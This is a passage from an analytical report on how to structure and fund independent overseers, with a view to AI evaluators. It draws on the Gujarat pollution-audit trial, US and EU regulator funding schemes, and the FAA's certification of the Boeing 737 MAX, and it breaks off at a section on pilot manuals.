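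Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of CDOs, which are bundles of debt that banks cut up and sell. The agency's surveillance team, which monitored existing deals, judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The size of the disagreement between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same company, differences in methods between agencies can't explain the gap in accuracy. The surveillance team's obvious advantage was its distance from the sale, though it may have had others.

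American officials tried several fixes. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to upfront payment. An agency would then earn something even if the issuer disliked its opinion, but the issuer could still choose which agency to ask next time.

In 2010 the Senate voted for a much bigger change, an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker. A board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have assigned a rating agency to make the initial rating of each complex debt product. The final Dodd-Frank Act weakened this by telling the SEC to study the problem first and letting it choose a different system if it thought one would serve the public better. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a round table. The SEC held one in May 2013 but did not adopt an assignment rule afterward.

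Opponents of the plan had an interest in defeating it, but they also had a real argument. An agency with a guaranteed flow of work has less reason to do it well, and investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. Paying agencies for accuracy can address the first objection, but accuracy takes a long time to measure. If an agency correctly gives each of 100 bonds a 1% chance of default, and defaults are independent, two or more bonds will still default about 26% of the time. The default rate will then be at least double the agency's estimate, making the agency look too optimistic even though it was right. In a slump, bonds default together, which makes the agency's record even harder to judge.

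Congress also came close to requiring companies to rotate their financial auditors when it reformed the profession in 2002. Three former SEC chairmen supported the requirement, but Congress left it out. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors, but they had spent two years testing such a reform.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

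Gujarat is one of India's main industrial states and has some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court created a system of environmental audits because ordinary inspections were not enforcing the pollution limits. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to both the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

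The court's rules included some safeguards for auditors' independence. A team of auditors could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plant still picked the firm and paid it. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants admitted paying an average of 24,000 rupees. Proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples they reported. The regulator assumed that the reports were unreliable and barely read them.

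Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for half of the eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories. A random draw put 233 in the treatment group and left 240 under the old rules. It ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the treatment had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
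2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

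Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the control plants, without warning the auditors. The study therefore had an independent measurement of what the auditors were suspected of lying about, which research on dishonesty rarely has.

Auditors' false readings clustered just below the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At control plants, auditors put 73% of their particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. In the repeat measurements, only 19% fell in that band and 59% were over the limit. The repeats also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, since an auditor who invents a reading has no reason to find out that a plant is clean.

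| Share of readings | Control plants | Treated plants |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 28.8% | about 5.4% |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% |

The treatment cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or 81%. The measure of false reporting is the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant minus the share that the repeat visits found compliant. Emissions vary from day to day, so a mismatch on any one reading doesn't prove that the auditor lied. But ordinary variation would push the auditors' readings up as often as down, so it wouldn't explain a consistent gap between the two shares.

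Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so the researchers could check whether the treatment had simply attracted better auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treated plant than at a control plant. The firms told the truth only where it was in their interest, rather than becoming more honest in general. This is probably the study's most useful result for anyone designing an oversight system.

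#### What happened to the pollution

Better reports are useful only if someone acts on them. About six months after the last audit visits, surveyors measured emissions at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate for air pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

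The average depends heavily on a few very dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had bad records and other samples from them were also far above average. Their argument is persuasive, but the size of the improvement in pollution is still much less certain than the improvement in honesty.

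The share of readings within the legal limit rose by under three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants that cut their pollution were those far above the limit, because the regulator mostly reserved its severe penalties for them. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's electricity made up over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but fewer than 10% of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit.

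Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. The cost estimate includes only part of what plants spent on cleaning up, and the benefit estimate depends on a rough guess at the damage each unit of pollution does.

#### Which part did the work

The trial can't show which part of the package worked, because each treated plant got all of it and 473 plants were too few to test the parts separately. The study therefore doesn't prove that either random assignment or paying auditors from a pool works on its own.

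Treated auditors reported higher pollution from the start, a year before their pay depended on accuracy, so the other parts of the treatment must have had some effect without the bonus. When the bonus began, their reported readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after allowing for the trend. This suggests the bonus also helped, but it began for all treated auditors at the same time, so something else that changed for them then could also explain the rise.

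Extra pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs and 21,000 to their income. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could also have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. Assigning auditors to plants has a similar weakness on its own. A plant can still bribe the auditor it is assigned, and even an honest auditor can't afford to take samples if the fee doesn't cover them. Repeat measurements would be less effective if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Each part of the reform seems to depend on the others, which is a reason to be wary of adopting only the cheapest one.

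#### How far the result carries

The trial lasted two years. Over a longer period, plants might have found ways to influence their assigned auditors, or auditors might have colluded with the people who checked them. The trial also took place under a regulator that sometimes cut off factories' electricity.

Pollution is easier to check than most of what overseers examine, because someone else can measure it again ten days later. The safety of a drug, the soundness of a bank and the risk of a bond take years to become clear, and even then a bad outcome may be bad luck. Repeat checks are still possible in those fields, but they would have to compare one expert's judgement with another's. Both experts might make the same mistake, and an auditor paid to agree with a second opinion may learn to guess that opinion instead of investigating.

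Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms that could do roughly the same job. Financial auditors need time to learn a large client's books, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that their assignments might need to last longer than a year. Random assignment achieves little where only two or three overseers are competent, since each will soon be assigned to the same firm again. The pooled funds that some people propose for AI evaluators would have to deal with this, as would any attempt to stop AI companies from choosing their own evaluators.

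Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that having only a few large firms in a market doesn't keep reporting reliable without a regulator behind it. A famous audit firm does have more to lose from a scandal, and there was some sign in Gujarat that reputation matters, because auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But the big American rating agencies were famous too, and that didn't keep their ratings reliable.

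The regulator then has to act on what it learns. Once Gujarat's auditors stopped hiding pollution, the worst polluters cleaned up because they expected punishment. At Washington Mutual, the examiners had already reported the problems to their own agency. Assigning them at random would have changed very little, because their superiors decided not to act, and the bank could switch to another regulator.

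## Statutory funding: levies, appropriations and pooled funds

Countrywide could switch bank regulators, and pay its fees to the new one, because American law let it choose. A legislature can remove that kind of choice by setting the overseer's funding in statute. It can require firms to pay regardless of what they think of the overseer, or it can fund the overseer from taxes and charge the firms nothing.

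A funding statute has to settle who pays, by what formula, who sets the total, who holds the money, and whether payment can depend on what the overseer finds. Who holds the money matters because the power to charge a fee is legally separate from the power to spend it, as explained in GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015), a guide from the audit office of the US Congress. Some American agencies collect fees that they cannot spend until Congress appropriates them, so the industry pays but Congress decides how much the agency gets.

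The main schemes differ on nearly every point except the last.

| Overseer | Who pays | Formula | Who sets the total | Who holds the money | Link to findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactor operators and other licensees, plus taxpayers for about 16% | Hours of work for a firm, plus an annual charge | Congress | The agency, within its appropriation | None on its income, though extra inspection hours cost the firm more |
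| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Listed companies and broker-dealers | For listed companies, stock-market value | The board, with its parent regulator's approval | The board | None |
| European Commission, for large online platforms | The platforms | Number of services and users, up to 0.05% of profit | The Commission, from its own cost estimate | The EU budget, as earmarked revenue | None |
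| US offshore drilling regulator | Taxpayers and oil companies | Flat fees for platforms and rigs | Congress | The agency, within its appropriation | None |
| UK and US government AI institutes | Taxpayers | None | Government and legislature | Their parent departments | None |
| Pool proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | AI companies | Sliding scale based on expected work | A publicly accountable body | A separate administrator | Forbidden |

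### Reactor fees under a congressional budget

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects America's civilian reactors. Congress gave it a budget of $971.5 million for fiscal 2026, and it must recover $818.8 million (84%) of that in fees, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Taxpayers cover the rest, which pays for work that Congress or the NRC has exempted from fees, such as support for state regulators and free licensing for non-profit universities.

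The NRC charges $337 an hour for work specific to one firm, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. These bills should bring in $188.2 million, and annual charges make up the remaining $630.6 million of fee revenue. The annual charge for each of the 95 operating reactors is $5,554,000, plus $325,000 for the oversight of spent fuel and decommissioning.

Hourly billing doesn't reward the NRC for dragging out its reviews, because Congress has already fixed the total the agency collects in fees. If staff spend an extra 1,000 hours on an application, the applicant owes another $337,000 and the annual charges have to raise about that much less. A harsh inspection doesn't reduce the NRC's income either, since the operator still owes its annual charge. The operator may well pay more, because follow-up inspections are also billed by the hour, which gives it a reason to resent the inspectors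 but no way to cut their funding.

Congress has changed the formula twice in recent years. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019, raised the share of its budget that the NRC must recover through fees from about 90% to roughly 100%, excluding exempt work. It also capped a reactor's annual charge at the 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. The cap is now $6.537 million, almost $1 million above the actual charge. If the NRC needed the same sum from 80 reactors instead of 95, each would owe about $6.6 million, which is above the cap. Congress would then have to cover the difference or shrink the regulator. Compulsory fees protect an overseer from an angry firm better than from the decline of the whole industry.

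The 2024 ADVANCE Act excluded most overheads from the hourly rate that the nuclear safety regulator charges applicants with advanced reactor designs. The reduced rate is now $154, and taxpayers are covering $19.4 million of those overheads this year. Congress was using the regulator's charges to promote a technology that the regulator oversees. The international guide on nuclear regulators warns against something similar when it advises keeping promoters of nuclear power away from the regulator's budget.

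A presidential executive order of May 2025 called for fixed deadlines on the NRC's decisions, enforced by fixed caps on its hourly charges. The NRC issued the caps in June 2026, and they took effect in August. *NRC Finalizes Fee Rule to Increase Cost Certainty and Lower Barriers* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026) presents them as a way to give companies more certainty about costs. Once a review reaches its cap, the applicant pays nothing for further hours, and the cost presumably moves to everyone else's annual charges. A refusal costs the applicant no less than an approval, so the cap doesn't directly reward leniency. But doubtful applications tend to take the longest, and a manager who overruns on one will have to explain why, so the caps could create some of the same pressure as the FDA's review deadlines.

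Fee income also did little to protect the NRC's workforce. In its fee rule, the NRC expects the staff who work directly on its missions to fall by about 121, or 7%, to 1,582. Most of the fall comes from resignations, many of them under a government-wide programme that paid federal employees to leave, and a small part comes from a change in how the NRC counts certain posts. Its total budget rose by $27.4 million in the same year, partly to pay for construction work on an office move. The hourly rate charged to licensees rose from $318 to $337, mainly because the overheads were spread across fewer people. Neither the smaller workforce nor the higher rate required any threat from licensees.

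### A levy on companies the overseer doesn't inspect

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It gets most of its money from the accounting support fee, a levy on listed companies and broker-dealers. Unusually, the audit firms don't pay this levy. In 2026 listed companies owe $280.3 million and broker-dealers $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*.

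An audit firm that gets a harsh inspection report therefore has no levy payment to withhold. A listed company can't withhold its share either, because non-payment triggers legal action, as Kalkar and colleagues note. Listed companies aren't neutral, since they hire the auditors and some may prefer an undemanding audit, but each has little money at stake. The law divides the listed companies' part of the levy in proportion to their stock-market value, so a company worth a thousandth of the total pays about $280,000.

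The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, must approve both its budget and the levy. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) shows how closely the SEC examines them. The PCAOB described its plans for 2026 in March 2025, received guidance and submitted a preliminary budget. SEC staff reviewed the figures, and the SEC sent a "passback" letter in November. The PCAOB voted on the budget in December, and the SEC approved it in January 2026.

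The White House budget office treats the PCAOB's budget as subject to the automatic federal spending cuts that date from 2011, although the money doesn't come from taxes. The PCAOB therefore has to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. It gets the sum back the following year, so the effect is mostly a delay.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the PCAOB. *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (TXCPA, 2025) reports that a House committee approved the plan on 30 April and the full House passed it on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The SEC would have taken over the PCAOB's duties within a year, but it would have lost the power to collect the levy (Flook, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*, 2025). The bill would therefore have moved audit oversight from a levy to general appropriations. The SEC had set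 aside up to $100 million for the extra work, about a quarter of what the PCAOB was spending.

The bill was on a fast track that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that aren't really about the budget off that track. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the plan broke this rule, so abolition would need 60 votes out of 100, which its supporters didn't have.

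The PCAOB survived, but it has been shrinking. Its budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million for 2026, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. It has approved $350 million for 2027, still subject to the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), which would bring the cut to about 12% in two years, before inflation. Thomson Reuters attributes the 2026 cuts to pressure from the SEC and reports that the PCAOB planned to go from 864 staff to 817 during the year. The 2026 cut is smaller when compared with expected spending, because the budget was only 3.7% below what the PCAOB expected to spend in 2025.

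The SEC also replaced the PCAOB's leadership. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor who held senior posts at EY, one of the biggest firms that the PCAOB inspects. According to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, such turnover is not new when the administration changes. Experience at an audit firm is useful for the job, but a former partner of an inspected firm can still end up leading the PCAOB even when a levy keeps that firm from controlling its income.

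None of this proves that anyone was punishing the PCAOB for its findings. Supporters of abolition cited waste and duplication. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, called oversight of the PCAOB "a crucial check" on its power over audit firms and compared the levy to a tax, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). He has a point, because if a body can compel thousands of companies to pay, someone accountable to the public should be able to question the amount.

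### Platform fees in the European Union

Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on illegal content and transparency, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services pay for their own supervision. The charge came to about €58 million for 2025, according to Euronews (2025).

To work out each fee, the Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them by the number of services it supervises. It then adjusts each service's share for its number of users and the number of days it was supervised. Suppose the costs are €30 million and three services, all supervised for the full year, have 50, 100 and 150 million users. Each starts with a basic amount of €10 million, and the adjusted fees are €5 million, €10 million and €15 million.

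No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year, a cap the European Commission (2023) set out in its draft fee rules. If the provider of the biggest service in the example made a profit of €10 billion, it would pay €5 million instead of €15 million. A provider that made a loss would pay nothing, however much work it caused. In its lawsuit, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, complained that this made profitable companies pay for the others. The sums are small for such companies, though. Meta made about $23 billion in 2022, so its fee for the first year was capped at around $12 million.

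Meta and TikTok both challenged their fees for 2023. To compare the platforms, the Commission had counted users with a common method built from outside companies' data, which it attached to the individual fee decisions. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions in two judgments, including *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and so belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can veto. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the rulings, *Digital Services Act* (2025), adds that the judges found no error in the companies' duty to pay. The court kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could redo them. The Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Meta and TikTok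 got no money back.

*Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) reports that the judges did not decide whether the fee formula could fairly rely on outside data about user numbers. In March 2026 the EU's Official Journal published further challenges from Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the adult site Stripchat. The companies object to the user counts and to the use of a whole group's profit to set the fee ceiling, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

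A firm that cannot refuse to pay a levy can still sue over how it was calculated, and every number it disputes gives it another ground to do so. Defending these suits takes up the overseer's time and lawyers. Suing is a weak form of retaliation, though, because the firm can't choose the result and, in these cases, the Commission kept the money while the courts decided. The Commission could have avoided the 2025 defeat by putting the whole formula into a general rule before it billed anyone.

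### Fees as the cure for a starved regulator

The strongest argument for charging industry comes from the Minerals Management Service, the publicly funded agency in charge of offshore safety when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. The agency's budget had reached a low point in 1996, just as drilling was moving into much deeper water, according to *Deep Water*, the presidential commission's January 2011 report on the disaster.

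The agency also collected billions of dollars a year for the government in royalties and lease payments. Slower and safer drilling could reduce that revenue, so the government had a financial reason to be lenient. Public funding also had not prevented close ties between the agency's staff and the industry. A month after the explosion, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that inspectors in the agency's Louisiana office had accepted gifts from oil companies.

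The presidential commission recommended an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, led by a director with a fixed term. It proposed that the oil industry pay for offshore regulation through fees, much as telecommunications companies pay for the Federal Communications Commission. The commission reasoned that companies profiting from a publicly owned resource should pay for their own oversight, and that a regulator with its own steady income could hire engineers who understood deep wells.

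Congress did only part of this. The Interior Department had already begun splitting the agency to separate safety from revenue collection. In the spending law for fiscal 2012, Congress raised inspection fees to bring in about $62 million. Operators would pay between $10,500 and $31,500 a year for each platform and $30,500 for each inspection of a deep-water rig. But Congress put the fees in an annual spending law and kept control of the agency's total budget, so the industry began to pay a larger share without the regulator gaining an independent income. Former members of the presidential commission gave Congress a D for its response in 2012.

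More money might not have prevented the blowout, which the commission blamed mostly on bad management at BP and its contractors. But the case counts against a simple preference for public money. Although no oil company could cancel the Minerals Management Service's budget, Congress could let it fall behind the industry without anyone having to object to any particular inspection.

### What the legislature can still do

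A firm cannot stop paying in response to a finding when the overseer is funded by public money or a compulsory levy. But the legislators who wrote the law still have power over the overseer, and that power can be greater than any client's. An overseer with a single statutory source can lose all its funding in one vote, which in the earlier model leaves it as exposed as an overseer with one private client.

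A firm can drop an evaluator by not answering an email, but to cut a statutory budget it has to persuade many politicians, usually in public, and the cut also hurts the overseer's work on every other firm. The risk of a cut gives an overseer a reason to stay quiet only to the extent that its findings affect that risk. The PCAOB lost in the House by a single vote, but an inspector who expected the same result whatever the inspections found had no reason to soften a report. Nobody has shown that the audit firms instigated the bill.

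If Congress does nothing, an annual appropriation runs out but a standing levy continues. The government shutdown in October and November 2025 gives a rough comparison. Licensees pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, but the shutdown still affected the agency because Congress must appropriate the money. The agency lists the shutdown among the reasons for lower hourly billings. For the PCAOB, which is funded by a levy, the effect recorded in the SEC's order on its budget was a late passback letter.

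But a later Congress can change any funding clause. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve to protect it from yearly budget fights, up to a limit of 12% of a fixed measure of the Reserve's operating expenses. In 2025, Senate Republicans proposed lowering that limit to zero. Orrick's *Senate Parliamentarian rejects Senate’s 0 percent proposal on CFPB funding* (2025) reports that the parliamentarian blocked this under the Byrd Rule, on the same day as the plan to abolish the PCAOB, and that senators then proposed 6.5%. Congress enacted the 6.5% limit by simple majority that July, cutting the bureau's maximum income by almost half.

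The bureau's opponents had openly wanted it weaker for years. They saw the cut as proper democratic control, since voters had elected people who disliked the bureau. A safety overseer that no elected body could restrain would have its own problems, including little reason to keep its costs down. But a good statute can partly shield an overseer's budget from reactions to its findings. Fixing the total for several years would help, because a legislator angered by a report would have to wait until the next review to seek a cut, and might no longer be angry by then. It would also help to have a formula that raises the total automatically as the industry grows, which the Minerals Management Service lacked.

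### Paying for AI oversight

The two best-known government bodies that test AI models get all their money from general government funds. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and had about £66 million a year in 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory. Congress allowed the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, roughly a hundredth of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget.

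AI companies cannot reduce either sum by refusing to pay, so their influence over these institutes comes through access. Governments have financial influence, and the American government has more of it than the British. British departments receive budgets for several years at a time, while the American centre depends on annual appropriations and on how its parent agency uses them. In February 2025 American news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires, a category that included much of the new institute's staff. Far fewer were eventually dismissed. In June the Commerce Department gave the institute its present name, which drops the word "safety", and a new remit with more emphasis on American competitiveness. Neither the dismissals nor the June changes required a vote in Congress or a complaint from a developer.

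New York seems to have chosen a levy. Its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 on condition that it be amended, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The amendments create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already charges its costs to the banks and insurers it regulates, and the amended act appears to charge each large frontier developer a share of the office's expenses in the same way. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has no track record yet. With so few companies to charge, each share will be large, and the companies may dispute the formula, as happened in Europe.

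A levy on developers could also pay for private evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose this for "independent verification organisations", licensed private bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. Companies would have to pay into a pool in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much evaluation their products are likely to need. One public body would license the evaluators. A fund administrator under that body would have its own governance, with no seats for evaluators or AI companies. It would collect the money, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it.

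Evaluators would bid for the work, as in a public tender, by submitting a plan of the tests they meant to run. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules would discard technically inadequate bids, then compare the costs of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, the work would rotate among them or go to competition. A company could object to its evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of expertise, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay in stages, as the evaluator collected its data, handed over its evidence and submitted its report. An evaluator would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding extra faults. The administrator would not see the findings, so that they couldn't affect its later decisions.

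Compulsory payment matters because firms that fund an overseer voluntarily can stop paying. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its platforms, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. Meta can't take that money back, but the trust depends on top-ups from Meta to keep going. The International Accord on safety in clothing factories charges only the brands that have signed up, on a sliding scale. Like Meta, these brands can't interfere with money they have already handed over, but they can decide whether to give more.

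The proposal assigns auditors and pays them from a central pool, as the Gujarat trial did, but it is weaker on the repeat tests that kept Gujarat's auditors honest. In Gujarat, independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve money for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto, but the administrator would release it only on documented evidence of a risk. Gujarat's false readings would often have escaped such a check, because auditors put them just under the legal limit, where they looked normal. Repeating a small share of tests, chosen at random, would fix this. The payment rule has a similar weakness. Payment depends on whether the evaluator was competent and followed its approved plan, so an evaluator could follow an undemanding plan and be paid in full. If reviewers noticed, their quality reviews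 would count against the evaluator when the next job came up.

The pool would also still need a legislature, because Kalkar and colleagues want a law to compel payment. They also want a public body to approve the budget and the fees, modelled on the SEC's control of the PCAOB, their main example. The pool would then share that example's main weakness, since the SEC used its control to press for a smaller budget. Most of the necessary laws and institutions don't exist yet. California passed a law in September 2026 to license verification organisations, but it doesn't oblige any company to use one. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Unless someone else assigns and pays those auditors, the developers will hire them, much as Gujarat's factories once hired theirs.

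## Reliance on the manufacturer's data and staff: the FAA and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe, gets most of its money from taxes on airline tickets, air freight and fuel, and the rest from general revenue. Boeing pays it no fee for certifying an airliner. Boeing can't cut the FAA's income or take its application to a rival agency, so if the FAA depends on Boeing, it must be for data and staff.

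Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how heavily the FAA depended on Boeing. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people on board. Each time, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that kept pushing the nose down. The FAA had certified the design in March 2017 without fully understanding that software.

Afterwards the FAA convened specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, who reported their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is harsher than the technical review, but the two agree on most of the facts.

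### How the FAA certifies a design

The manufacturer writes most of the documents on which certification depends. For the MAX, the process went roughly like this:

1. Boeing applied in June 2012 and agreed with the FAA which rules the aircraft had to meet. The MAX was a new version of a 1967 design, so some parts could meet older rules. The two sides recorded difficult points in "issue papers".
2. Boeing drew up 91 certification plans, which set out how it would show that the aircraft met the rules.
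3. Boeing's engineers listed the ways each system could fail and ranked the failures from minor to catastrophic. The ranking determines how unlikely a failure must be and how much backup a system needs. A "system safety assessment" then argues that the design is safe enough.
4. Boeing tested the design in simulators and in the air. FAA pilots joined some of the official test flights.
5. For each requirement, an FAA engineer or an authorised Boeing employee judged whether the design complied.
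6. A separate group of FAA pilots decided how much training airline crews would need.

The FAA then issued a type certificate, which covers the design. Each aircraft that leaves the factory also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

The FAA read only part of this material, some of it late. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the agency received a summary of the failure rankings, while the detailed analysis and some important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal "coordination sheets". The summary arrived when the FAA was about to authorise official flight tests, much too late to influence the design. As in the earlier example of the ten test records, the firm largely decided which evidence the overseer saw. Unlike the overseer in that example, the FAA could have demanded the rest before it issued a certificate.

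### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA may authorise a company's own employees to carry out checks on its behalf, which is known as delegation. Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 people for this work. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Those engineers had to check the unit's work and make the findings that the FAA had not delegated. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the job.

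The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated acceptance of 79 of the 91 plans, or 87%. The review team had not studied other manufacturers exhaustively, but it thought the FAA rarely delegated acceptance of whole plans.

Delegation also brings back the financial dependence that tax funding had removed, because Boeing pays a delegated employee's entire salary. In terms of the earlier model, *V* is close to zero for the FAA but very large for the employee making the finding. Boeing also controlled how these employees could talk to the agency. The review found that delegated engineers had to try to settle a problem inside Boeing before taking it to the FAA. They could contact the agency directly only to clarify an agreed method of showing compliance, and then had to give their unit a summary of the conversation.

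### What happened to the information about MCAS

The software involved in both crashes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To correct this, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

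#### Describing the software

In mid-2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only within the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s already had. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to this plan.

Boeing replied to the House committee that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the software from regulators and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But the inspector general of the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent, found that FAA engineers did not examine MCAS in detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions. The House committee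 quotes this explanation from the inspector general's timeline of the certification (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020).

#### Giving it more power

In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

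This made it more important for pilots to react quickly. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees. If the pilot did nothing, it would keep moving for about five more seconds, until it reached the new limit. MCAS could also activate again after a pilot had corrected it, as it did more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

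Boeing already had reason to doubt the four-second figure. In a November 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the assumption. That guidance was for test pilots, who know which fault is coming.

#### The safety assessment

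Boeing did not update all its safety documents to reflect the redesign. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment still did not describe the low-speed version. The House committee added that Boeing had not repeated its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed.

The review team also objected to some of Boeing's arithmetic. Boeing had ranked one MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than about one in ten million. In its assessment, Boeing multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. The system could therefore fail 1,000 times as often, or once in 10,000, and still pass. The team thought the one-in-a-thousand figure belonged to a method for choosing flight tests and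 should not have counted towards this requirement.

The FAA had intended to approve the most relevant safety assessments itself. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version of the stabiliser assessment and delegated the approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the assessment of the automatic flight controls because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing's unit approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

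#### The pilot manuals

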